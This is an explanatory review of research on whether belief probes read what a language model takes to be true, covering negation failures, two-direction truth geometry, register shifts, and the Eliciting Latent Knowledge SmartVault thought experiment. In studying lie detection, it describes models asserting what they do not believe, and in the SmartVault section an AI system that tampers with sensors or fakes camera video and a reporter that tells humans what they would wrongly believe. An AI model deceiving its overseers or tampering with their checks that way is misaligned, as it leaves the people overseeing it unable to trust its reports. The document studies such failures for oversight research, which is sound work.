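# Do probes read what a language model believes? Failures of transfer, the human simulator and prominent-feature confounds

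## What a belief probe measures and what a valid reading requires

A belief probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal computations to find out whether the model takes a given statement to be true. Researchers usually turn to probes because they distrust what models say. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model's answer to a question about its own beliefs is just generated text, which the model can produce without using any internal record of what it takes to be true. A probe uses the model's internal computations instead of its answer. If it works, it could show that a model represents a claim as false while asserting it, or what a model has concluded about a question that no human can settle.

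The difficulty is that a probe can be right about nearly every sentence in its test set and still not be reading belief.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers update these lists in sequence, and at each layer a token's list can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The list at a given token and layer is called an activation. Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines, has 34 layers, and each activation holds 2,560 numbers. In "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can reflect the whole sentence, which is why probes usually read the activation at the last token.

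A linear probe turns an activation *a* into a single score:

s = w·a + b

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *a*, w·a is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero counts as "true". Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is called a truth direction.

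One common way to choose *w* is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average penalty over the training sentences. The penalty is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The recipe in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) is typical. It takes last-token activations from layers at least 40% of the way through the model, rescales each feature to mean zero and unit variance, penalises large weights, and tests the probe on a fourth subject area after training it on three.

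In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a simpler method. They subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and use the result as the direction, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. They do this because logistic regression can miss the truth direction even on clean data. If the model represents an unrelated property along a direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression will tilt *w* away from the truth direction to cancel the interference and better separate the training sentences. A property that varies independently of truth averages out of the class means, but the difference between them still includes any property correlated with truth.

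It is easier to build an accurate probe than to show that it measures belief. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe. Logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate, a method based on class means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the linear methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a linear classifier by Bürger and colleagues that correctly labelled 94% of unambiguous test statements from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

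Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.9 and −0.5, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

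A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. This differs from guessing because the activations separate the two kinds very well, but with the sign reversed, so flipping *w* would turn 0.05 into 0.95. Marks and Tegmark found the geometry behind such reversals in LLaMA-2-13B, where sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. (In the 70B version, they shared one direction.) For this reason, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance reading does not by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth. But knowing that the sign needs flipping requires labels from the new setting, and probes are of most interest where such labels do not exist.

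### Truth, belief and output

A probe may classify a statement as true because the statement is true, because the model believes it, or because the model is about to say it. Usually all three hold at once.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, pulled them apart on purpose. They implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, for instance that cakes typically bake at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. In one condition the model got a persuasive system prompt, that is, standing instructions placed before the conversation. In another it went through further training on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web texts. Both versions then applied most of the implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Under challenge they came apart. When the researchers set a second model to argue against the claims,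 the prompted model often gave them up, and its activations marked them as different from genuine knowledge. The retrained model mostly held on, and represented the claims much as it represented true statements, except where they contradicted basic world knowledge (gravity following an inverse cube law, say). If one takes these findings at face value and applies them to the sentence "Cakes typically bake at 450°F", the result is:

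| Version of the model | Is the sentence true? | Does the model take it to be true? | Does the model say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No | No | No |
| Persuasive system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Further training on documents | No | Yes | Yes |

A perfect probe of truth would give the sentence a low score in every row. A perfect probe of belief would give it a high score only in the bottom row, and a perfect probe of output would give it a high score in the bottom two rows.

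Ordinary conversation rarely produces such a clear pattern. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that was fitted to a model's first answer, then frozen and read again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. This could mean that the model's belief moved too, or that the probe had been tracking the answer from the start.

Researchers have no list of a model's beliefs to train on, so they generally train belief probes on statements they can mark true or false themselves, using truth labels in place of belief labels. This is reasonable where the model almost certainly knows the answer, which is why Marks and Tegmark kept to sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) explain what can justify this substitution. They count a model as believing a statement if the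 context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove some pressure to deny it, or if the model could not have done well on its training text without absorbing it. For well-known facts, the last condition holds for practically any competent model, and they see no need to check it case by case. Their target is still belief, so they define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true.

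*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) screens individual questions more carefully. It samples five answers to each question from the model in its default role as a helpful assistant, and discards the questions on which the assistant disagrees with the facts. For the remaining questions, the truth labels are also good labels of belief. The filter does no harm to the paper's own purpose, which is to separate belief from what a model says in role-play. But it removes every question on which the model is sincerely mistaken, and those are the only questions on which a probe of truth and a probe of belief would give different readings.

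A model may also have no view on some statements, such as claims about things that never appeared in its training data. A probe with only two labels must still classify these statements as true or false, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows such probes doing so with confidence. It concludes that a probe of this kind partly reflects the researchers' choice of labels.

### Why only disagreements are informative

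A probe can score highly on its training sentences without measuring truth. Suppose 1,000 training sentences are labelled correctly, and common opinion is right about 980 of them and wrong about the other 20. A probe that perfectly reads only common opinion scores 98% on these sentences, but 0% on a second set of 100 sentences chosen because common opinion about them is wrong. A perfect probe of truth would score 100% on both sets. A researcher could easily attribute the two-point gap on the training sentences to noise, and adding ten thousand more sentences with the same mix would not widen the gap.

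Errors in the labels can even make training favour the opinion probe over the truth probe. If the labellers share the common opinion on those 20 sentences, the opinion probe scores 100% and the truth probe 98%. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this possibility for real datasets.

A dataset can show which of two properties a probe tracks only if it includes sentences on which the properties differ. If they coincide on every sentence, the probe is equally accurate as a reading of either, however large the dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks", "believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others, and argue that probes of any of these would have performed impressively on the data they studied. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds coherence and likelihood. This overlap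 is hard to avoid because labelling requires settled questions, and on those textbooks, scientists and the public are mostly right.

Some alternative explanations for a probe's success can be tested on data where truth and the alternative diverge. One is that the probe merely separates probable text from improbable text. In Marks and Tegmark's sentences about which country a city is in, truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text (r = .85), but the correlation turns negative when the sentences contain "not" (r = −.63). After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns France the highest probability of any country. For Spanish translations the figures are .95 and −.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did well on the translations without "not" but worse than chance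 on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, which is good evidence that the model represents something about truth beyond plausibility. They say they cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed, because their sentences are all uncontroversial.

Three problems recur in research on belief probes, and each involves data that lack cases where truth differs from some other property the probe could learn. A probe fails to transfer when it has learned a property that accompanies truth in its training data but not in the new data. This happened when researchers tested probes for plain factual sentences on negated ones. A probe acts as a human simulator when it tracks what a human would conclude from the available evidence, an error that can't be detected on questions humans answer correctly. A probe can also pick up a prominent feature, one that accounts for much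 of the variation in the activations, whether or not it has to do with truth.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

A probe's accuracy is only weak evidence that it reads a model's beliefs, so other requirements are needed too. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements in all: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

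To meet the accuracy requirement, a probe's readings must be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. This rules out directions that don't consistently track truth even for plain facts. An interpreter of an unknown language likewise starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to topics like monetary policy. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is a poor test item because we can't assume the model has a true belief about it. A probe can also score well because the wording of a sentence gives away its label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the text alone, without a model's activations, and they reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on the "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. Similar accuracy from a probe on those sentences is almost no evidence that it reads the model's beliefs.

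Coherence requires readings to fit together as beliefs should. If "Paris is in France" scores high, its negation should score low, a paraphrase should score about the same, and the method should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". This requirement excludes probes of surface features such as word order or the presence of "not", but it does not isolate truth. For any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe of "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the basic negation test as easily as a probe of truth. Checking more of the probability axioms eliminates some candidates, but Levinstein and Herrmann judge that it comes nowhere near eliminating them all.

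Uniformity requires the same way of reading to work across subjects. A direction that works for numbers but fails for cities does not qualify, nor does one whose sign flips with the topic. In Garg's comparison, text-only classifiers trained on the number sentences fell to 0.49 on Spanish translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97, so wording learned from the number sentences cannot explain the probes' transfer. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for the measurer's convenience. A model might track truth in different places for different subjects, and it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation for a probe to find.

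The last criterion, use, excludes information that is present in the activations but does not affect what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast well by reversing every tip, but the reversed tips are not what the uncle believes, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from a model's activations even if the model does not believe them, because training rewards the probe only for matching the labels.

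Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads requires intervening on the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a probe's direction and measured whether the model then labeled false statements true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means it did so as confidently as for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the class-mean direction from the city sentences scored .77 and the logistic regression direction scored .13, although the two probes classified the test sentences about equally well. However, a class-mean direction from text labeled likely or unlikely scored .70. The intervention used plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, so tests of use also need statements on which the two disagree. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split between what a probe reads and what the model uses. Removing the parts of a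 model's computation that fed only the probe's score made the score collapse but rarely changed the model's output. Removing the parts that fed only the output changed the output every time and hardly moved the score.

What counts as proper use also depends on what the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a deceiver, who will say different things. One response is to infer belief from many kinds of behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and fitted a single number per case as the degree of belief. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some answers ranked the others correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Smolin and Wilder did not look at activations,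 but a probe could be checked against such a number instead of against the truth.

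## Probes trained on plain factual sentences and tested on negated ones

Adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false but barely changes its wording. Negation is therefore a simple way to test whether a probe has learned truth or something that merely correlates with it. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann applied this test to one of the first belief probes. The probe failed, and researchers have been trying to explain why ever since.

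### The original probe and its accuracy

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced the probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They compiled 6,084 sentences, roughly half of them true, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they built the sentences from a table of properties. They used hydrogen's row to write the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a value from another row to write the false one, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and two people checked the results.

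They fed each sentence to a language model, either Facebook's OPT-6.7b or Llama 2 7B, and recorded the activations at five of its 32 layers. For each layer, they trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to output the probability that the sentence was true. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the network could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy for Llama 2 7B ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of network did little better than guessing (54%) when trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model.

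Azaria and Mitchell's probe may have learned which things go together rather than which sentences are true. In the topics built from tables, a true sentence joins two things that belong together and a false one joins two that do not, so a probe that registered only whether hydrogen and 1 go together would do as well as a probe of truth. Sentences that deny a connection would distinguish these explanations, but the data contained few of them. In a separate comparison on a handful of new sentences, only "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" contained a negation. The probe gave them low scores, 0.03 and 0.08, which counts against pure association, since Aniston and acting do go together. But both sentences are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have got them right.

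### Accuracy on sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They read activations at layers 52, 56 and 60, added 10,000 sentences about capital cities, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. On affirmative sentences about a topic left out of training, the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time. They then negated sentences from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and obtained these accuracies:

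| Test sentences | Negated sentences in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | None | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Scientific facts, negated | None | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Scientific facts, negated | Companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | None | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | None | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
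| Companies, negated | Scientific facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would score about 50%. When the training data had no negated sentences, five of the six results fell below that. But the probes did not simply ignore "not". A probe that ignored it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so 82% accuracy on the facts would mean roughly 18% on their negations. The actual accuracy was 37%.

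In the second round of training, Levinstein and Herrmann included the affirmative originals of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other topic. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 63%, which they call surprisingly poor. They conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in the training sentences and stops doing so in only slightly different ones. The second round is weaker support for this than the first. The negated company sentences numbered 550, against about 16,000 affirmative sentences, so a probe could reach a low average penalty while handling negation badly. The affirmative originals may also have done harm, because a network that has learned to score "The earth orbits the sun" high has some reason to score a near-copy high as well. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably yield better probes.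 (A method that trains probes without labels did no better in their hands, with accuracies of 50% to 57%, usually because the probes had learned which sentences contained a negation.)

### Why passing the test would not settle the matter

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument would hold even if the probes had passed the tests on negated sentences. Sentences can only be labelled true or false if the question is settled, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". On settled questions, nearly everything true is also widely believed, so a probe may learn to detect what is widely believed instead of what is true. They compare this to an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground and then call a cow on sand a camel.

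Adding photographs of cows on sand to the training data fixes the image classifier. The equivalent for a truth probe is to add true sentences that most people reject, but whoever labels them must know better than most people. Labellers can do this for popular misconceptions, but not for questions that no human can answer.

Negated sentences do not help distinguish truth from wide belief, because negating a sentence reverses both. People who believe that the earth orbits the sun, for example, also reject the claim that it doesn't. The labels may even favour wide belief in places. The scientific facts include the sentence that humans have five senses, which many people would accept but which Levinstein and Herrmann describe as not unambiguously true.

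### Transfer between kinds of sentence

Marks and Tegmark addressed the experimental part of this criticism. They considered the earlier sentences confusing and built simpler ones from fixed templates: about 1,500 on which country a city is in, 354 on Spanish translations, and 1,980 number comparisons each for "larger than" and "smaller than". They also made negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". They trained linear probes on one or two of these sets and tested them on the others, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

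Adding negated city sentences to the affirmative ones raised the average accuracy on other sets, mainly because the probes did better on negated translations. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected this. Training on "larger than" together with "smaller than" also helped, which is more surprising because neither set contains "not" or resembles the rest of the data. In the two larger models, probes trained on this pair exceeded 95% accuracy on the Spanish translations, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used.

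They suggest that the activations may record both whether a sentence is true and whether its terms are closely associated, as Beijing and China are. The two features always agree in affirmative city sentences, so a probe trained only on those can rely on either. The features disagree in negated sentences, so a probe trained on both kinds has to rely on truth. The same explanation would apply to "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences if some feature other than truth is positively correlated with truth in one set and negatively correlated with it in the other.

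Close association is easy to confuse with text probability. Marks and Tegmark used the control described in the previous section to rule out text probability as an explanation for the transfer. They trained the control's probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th.

Probes also transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter model than in larger ones. In the smaller model, number sentences clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". An early failure of transfer may therefore be due as much to the model's small size as to a bad probe.

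### Moving activations along the direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model's answers depend on the activations their probes read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer moved when they replaced activations at the city name, at the end of the sentence about Chicago, or at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They trained their probes on activations at the end of the sentence.

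Next they shifted these activations along a probe's direction, just far enough for the probe to score the average false sentence like the average true one. The test sentences were Spanish translations. Directions obtained by subtracting class means gave these results, on the scale introduced earlier from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full switch of the model's label):

| Training sentences | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
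|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and their negations | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

The experiment shows that the model's later computation responds to changes along these directions, which accuracy alone could not show, but it does not show that any of the directions represents truth. Suppose the later layers choose between TRUE and FALSE by measuring the activation along some direction u. A shift θ changes that measurement by u·θ, so any shift that isn't at right angles to u will affect the answer, even if its direction represents something else. This may be why the direction for likely text works so well in the 13B model, which Marks and Tegmark leave unexplained. The 70B model offers better evidence for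 the truth directions, because all of them work for making the model treat true sentences as false (.89 to 1.03), while the direction for likely text has little effect (.27).

The two probes also shift activations by different amounts. The class-mean shift is the full difference between the average true and average false activations. The logistic regression shift is that difference projected onto the probe's direction, so it cannot be longer and is usually shorter. Some of the gap between the two methods in the 13B model (.77 against .13 for the city sentences) may therefore come from the smaller shift.

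Accuracy and effect can move in opposite directions. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made the probes better at classifying Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the class-mean shift from .71 to .26. The task also tests only how the model labels statements TRUE or FALSE, and a direction that governs those labels need not govern how the model uses the same information elsewhere.

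### Two directions and a worked reversal

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an equation. They took LLaMA-3-8B's activations at layer 12 for sentences on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and approximated every activation as

a = m + τ·g + τ·p·s

Here *m* is the average activation for the sentence's set, such as negated sentences about cities. The number τ is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and the polarity *p* is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The researchers estimate the directions *g* and *s* from the data by least squares. The direction *g* points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while *s* (here not a probe's score) points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

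The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So *s* tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. This is the close association that Marks and Tegmark had proposed.

Now consider a probe trained only on affirmative sentences. They all have p = +1, so the true ones average m + g + s and the false ones m − g − s. The class-mean direction is then 2(g + s), and since the factor of 2 does not affect the ranking, it can be dropped. If *g* and *s* are at right angles, the score of any sentence, measured from its set's average, is

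(g + s)·(τ·g + τ·p·s) = τ(|g|² + p|s|²)

If *g* has length 1 and *s* has length 2, the score is τ(1 + 4p), which is 5τ for affirmative sentences and −3τ for negated ones. Every true negated sentence then scores below every false negated one, so the AUROC on negated sentences is 0. If *s* has length 0.5, the score is τ(1 + 0.25p), which is 1.25τ for affirmative sentences and 0.75τ for negated ones, and the probe transfers perfectly.

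| Sentence | True? | Score when s has length 2 | Score when s has length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 5 | 1.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −5 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | −3 | 0.75 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 3 | −0.75 |

The outcome depends on whether *g* is longer than *s*. If they are equally long, all negated sentences get the same score and the probe does no better than chance on them. Real activations scatter around the values in the equation, so the AUROC moves gradually between 0 and 1 as the lengths change. Accuracy on affirmative sentences doesn't show whether a probe will reverse on negated ones. In the example, the probe that reverses has a wider margin on affirmative sentences than the other probe, 5 against 1.25.

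Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences solves the problem, because the contributions of *s* cancel and the class-mean direction becomes 2*g*. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Along *g*, the AUROC for separating true from false sentences was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along *s*, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones.

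They also built a classifier that uses *g* and adjusts the cut-off for polarity, because *m* differs between affirmative and negated sets. It correctly classified 93.9% of sentences on topics left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6% when trained on the same balanced data, so for these sentences the high accuracy came from the choice of data. *g* also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from training.

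The equation's two directions account for over 60% of the truth-related variation in the activations, but only about 10% of all variation. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still tell true city sentences from false ones, but it failed on other topics. The activations must therefore contain other features that correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic may rely on them.

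### How the reversal depends on the layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In their main example, the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated city sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well. A researcher who chose a layer by its accuracy on affirmative sentences could therefore have picked a probe that fails on negated ones.

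The equation predicts this if *g* grows relative to *s* from layer to layer. When the two are at right angles, each direction's share of the truth-related variation is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues put the share of *s* at about 0.38 and that of *g* at about 0.1, so a probe trained on affirmative sentences should reverse on negated ones. At layer 12 both shares are about 0.33, and the probe should be close to guessing. Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of a closely related model, where the direction learned from affirmative sentences alone failed to separate true negated sentences from false ones. In the middle layers *g* has the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

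Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences about cities and the direction that does so for negated ones are opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. In the equation these directions are g + s and g − s. Their dot product is |g|² − |s|², which goes from negative through zero to positive as g becomes longer than s.

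Sentence polarity alone cannot explain why the early probes have an AUROC near 0, although Poulis and colleagues say it is mainly what these probes capture. Every sentence in the negated set contains "not", so a probe that only detected negation would score them all about the same and have an AUROC near 0.5. To get near 0, a probe has to distinguish cities paired with the right country from those paired with the wrong one. More likely, the model links Paris with France in its early layers and computes how "not" changes the claim later.

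Layer depth does not readily explain the failure that started this line of research, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where *g* should have been dominant. Their model was older, their probes were nonlinear and their sentences were more varied, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

Poulis and colleagues tested statements that take several steps to check, including arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." True and false statements of these kinds became separable in deeper layers than simple facts did, and a few extra steps made transfer much worse. Instructing the model to judge whether the statement is correct also changed the probe's direction, and could improve transfer between factual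 tasks. A truth direction found in one of these settings may therefore not be the right one for the same model in another.

### What wording alone can predict

Transfer to a new set is evidence about a model only if the words of the sentences could not have produced it without the model. Garg expresses this with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a simple input allows, such as the text without any activations, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the available room that a probe recovers is

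(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the number comparisons, a probe can beat the text-only scores in the previous section by at most 0.03. For transfer from numbers to Spanish translations, the text-only score was 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. If the maximum score is 1, the probes closed (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 94%, of the gap between the text-only score and the maximum.

With negated sentences, the floor itself can drop below chance. Suppose that most of the training sentences that mention China are true. A text-only classifier will learn to score "China" high. Sentences ending in "not in China" will then be mostly false, and the classifier will rank them backwards, just as a probe with a long *s* would. So a below-chance result on negations does not by itself show that a model's activations contain a reversed truth signal, because word frequencies can do the same.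 (The worst results in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment came from probes that had not trained on the topic in question, which leaves less scope for this.)

The formula is also misleading when the floor is well below chance. With a floor of 0.3 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that guesses at random would seem to recover (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 29%, of the gap between them. In such cases, Garg reports the raw probe score instead.

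### Rephrasing and register

Unlike negation, rephrasing changes a sentence's wording without changing its truth, so a probe of truth should give a sentence and its paraphrase about the same score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), by Haller and colleagues, tested probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, on altered versions of true and false statements and found that small changes of wording made them fail. Haller and colleagues suggest that this is because the probes depend on superficial resemblance to text seen in training.

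Two design choices may have made the probes look more fragile. For the Azaria and Mitchell classifier, the researchers mixed all topics together before dividing the sentences into training and test sets, whereas the original study kept the test topic separate. A probe trained on mixed topics can rely on topic-specific wording, so it could lose more accuracy when the wording changes. The researchers also picked the layer that worked best on the unaltered sentences and used it for the altered ones. Given the negation results, there is little reason to expect that layer to transfer best.

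Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, argue that tests of transfer usually change style, subject and source at once, so nobody can tell which change made a probe do worse. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet style. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out questions.

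The average AUROC on held-out textbook versions was 0.775. Each change lowered it by a different amount:

| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other registers | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The register result is fairly encouraging, since the clinical notes and casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions under a reference model. Clinical notes were the hardest register for all four models. Training on a mixture of the four registers recovered about 0.06 of the loss on the three non-textbook ones. The drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting its questions in the style of MedQA made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), and the effects of specialty and register together are too small to explain it. Having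 ruled these out, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. If so, the probes had partly learned the style of wrong answers in one exam.

They also found, three years after Levinstein and Herrmann reported the problem, that the probes systematically classified correct sentences containing an explicit negation as false. They have not yet tested whether separating *g* from *s* would fix this.

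The prompts also make it unclear whether the probes read the model's belief or its upcoming reply. Each prompt asked whether the answer was medically correct and told the model to reply Yes or No. The probe read the activation at the last token of the question, when the model may already have been preparing its reply. In the two larger models, the probability of "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC within 0.01 of the probe's. A probe that had only learned to predict the reply would show the same pattern.

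## The SmartVault: a reporter that says what a human would believe

The probes in the previous section made errors on sentences that anyone can check, so researchers could see the errors and improve the training data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers questions that nobody can check. It describes a component that reads an AI system's internal state and answers every checkable question correctly, but answers the rest with whatever a human would mistakenly believe. The report, released by the Alignment Research Center, is entirely theoretical. It presents a thought experiment and a series of proposed remedies, each followed by a situation in which the remedy would fail.

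### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors and many actuators, which can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner lets an AI system choose the actions. The system's central part is a predictor, a neural network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted score.

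This procedure selects actions that produce good video, whether or not the diamond is safe. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a picture of an untouched room. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and the owner would be installing them to guard against the same system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

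Yet the predictor must have the missing information in some form. If the camera will show a diamond only because a screen hides the empty pedestal, the predictor can hardly predict the video correctly without representing the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A belief probe does a similar job for a language model, since it reads a state that the model computed to predict text.

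To train the reporter, people need episodes in which they know the answer. They could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough to see. They would hope that the reporter then also answers honestly about plans that no human understands, which is a case of easy-to-hard generalisation. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

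### Two ways to answer the same question

To show how the hope could fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it, together with the probability of each node's values given the nodes that point to it. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate probabilities for the rest, which is called inference. Real neural networks are much messier, but a training method that is supposed to work however the predictor reasons must also work in this simple case.

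The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and outputs the second part of the video. The people who label the episodes have their own Bayes net with different nodes. They see both parts of the video and the list of actions, infer what happened, and answer from the nodes the question is about.

The direct translator converts the predictor's inferred nodes into the human's. The predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that point, and answers accordingly.

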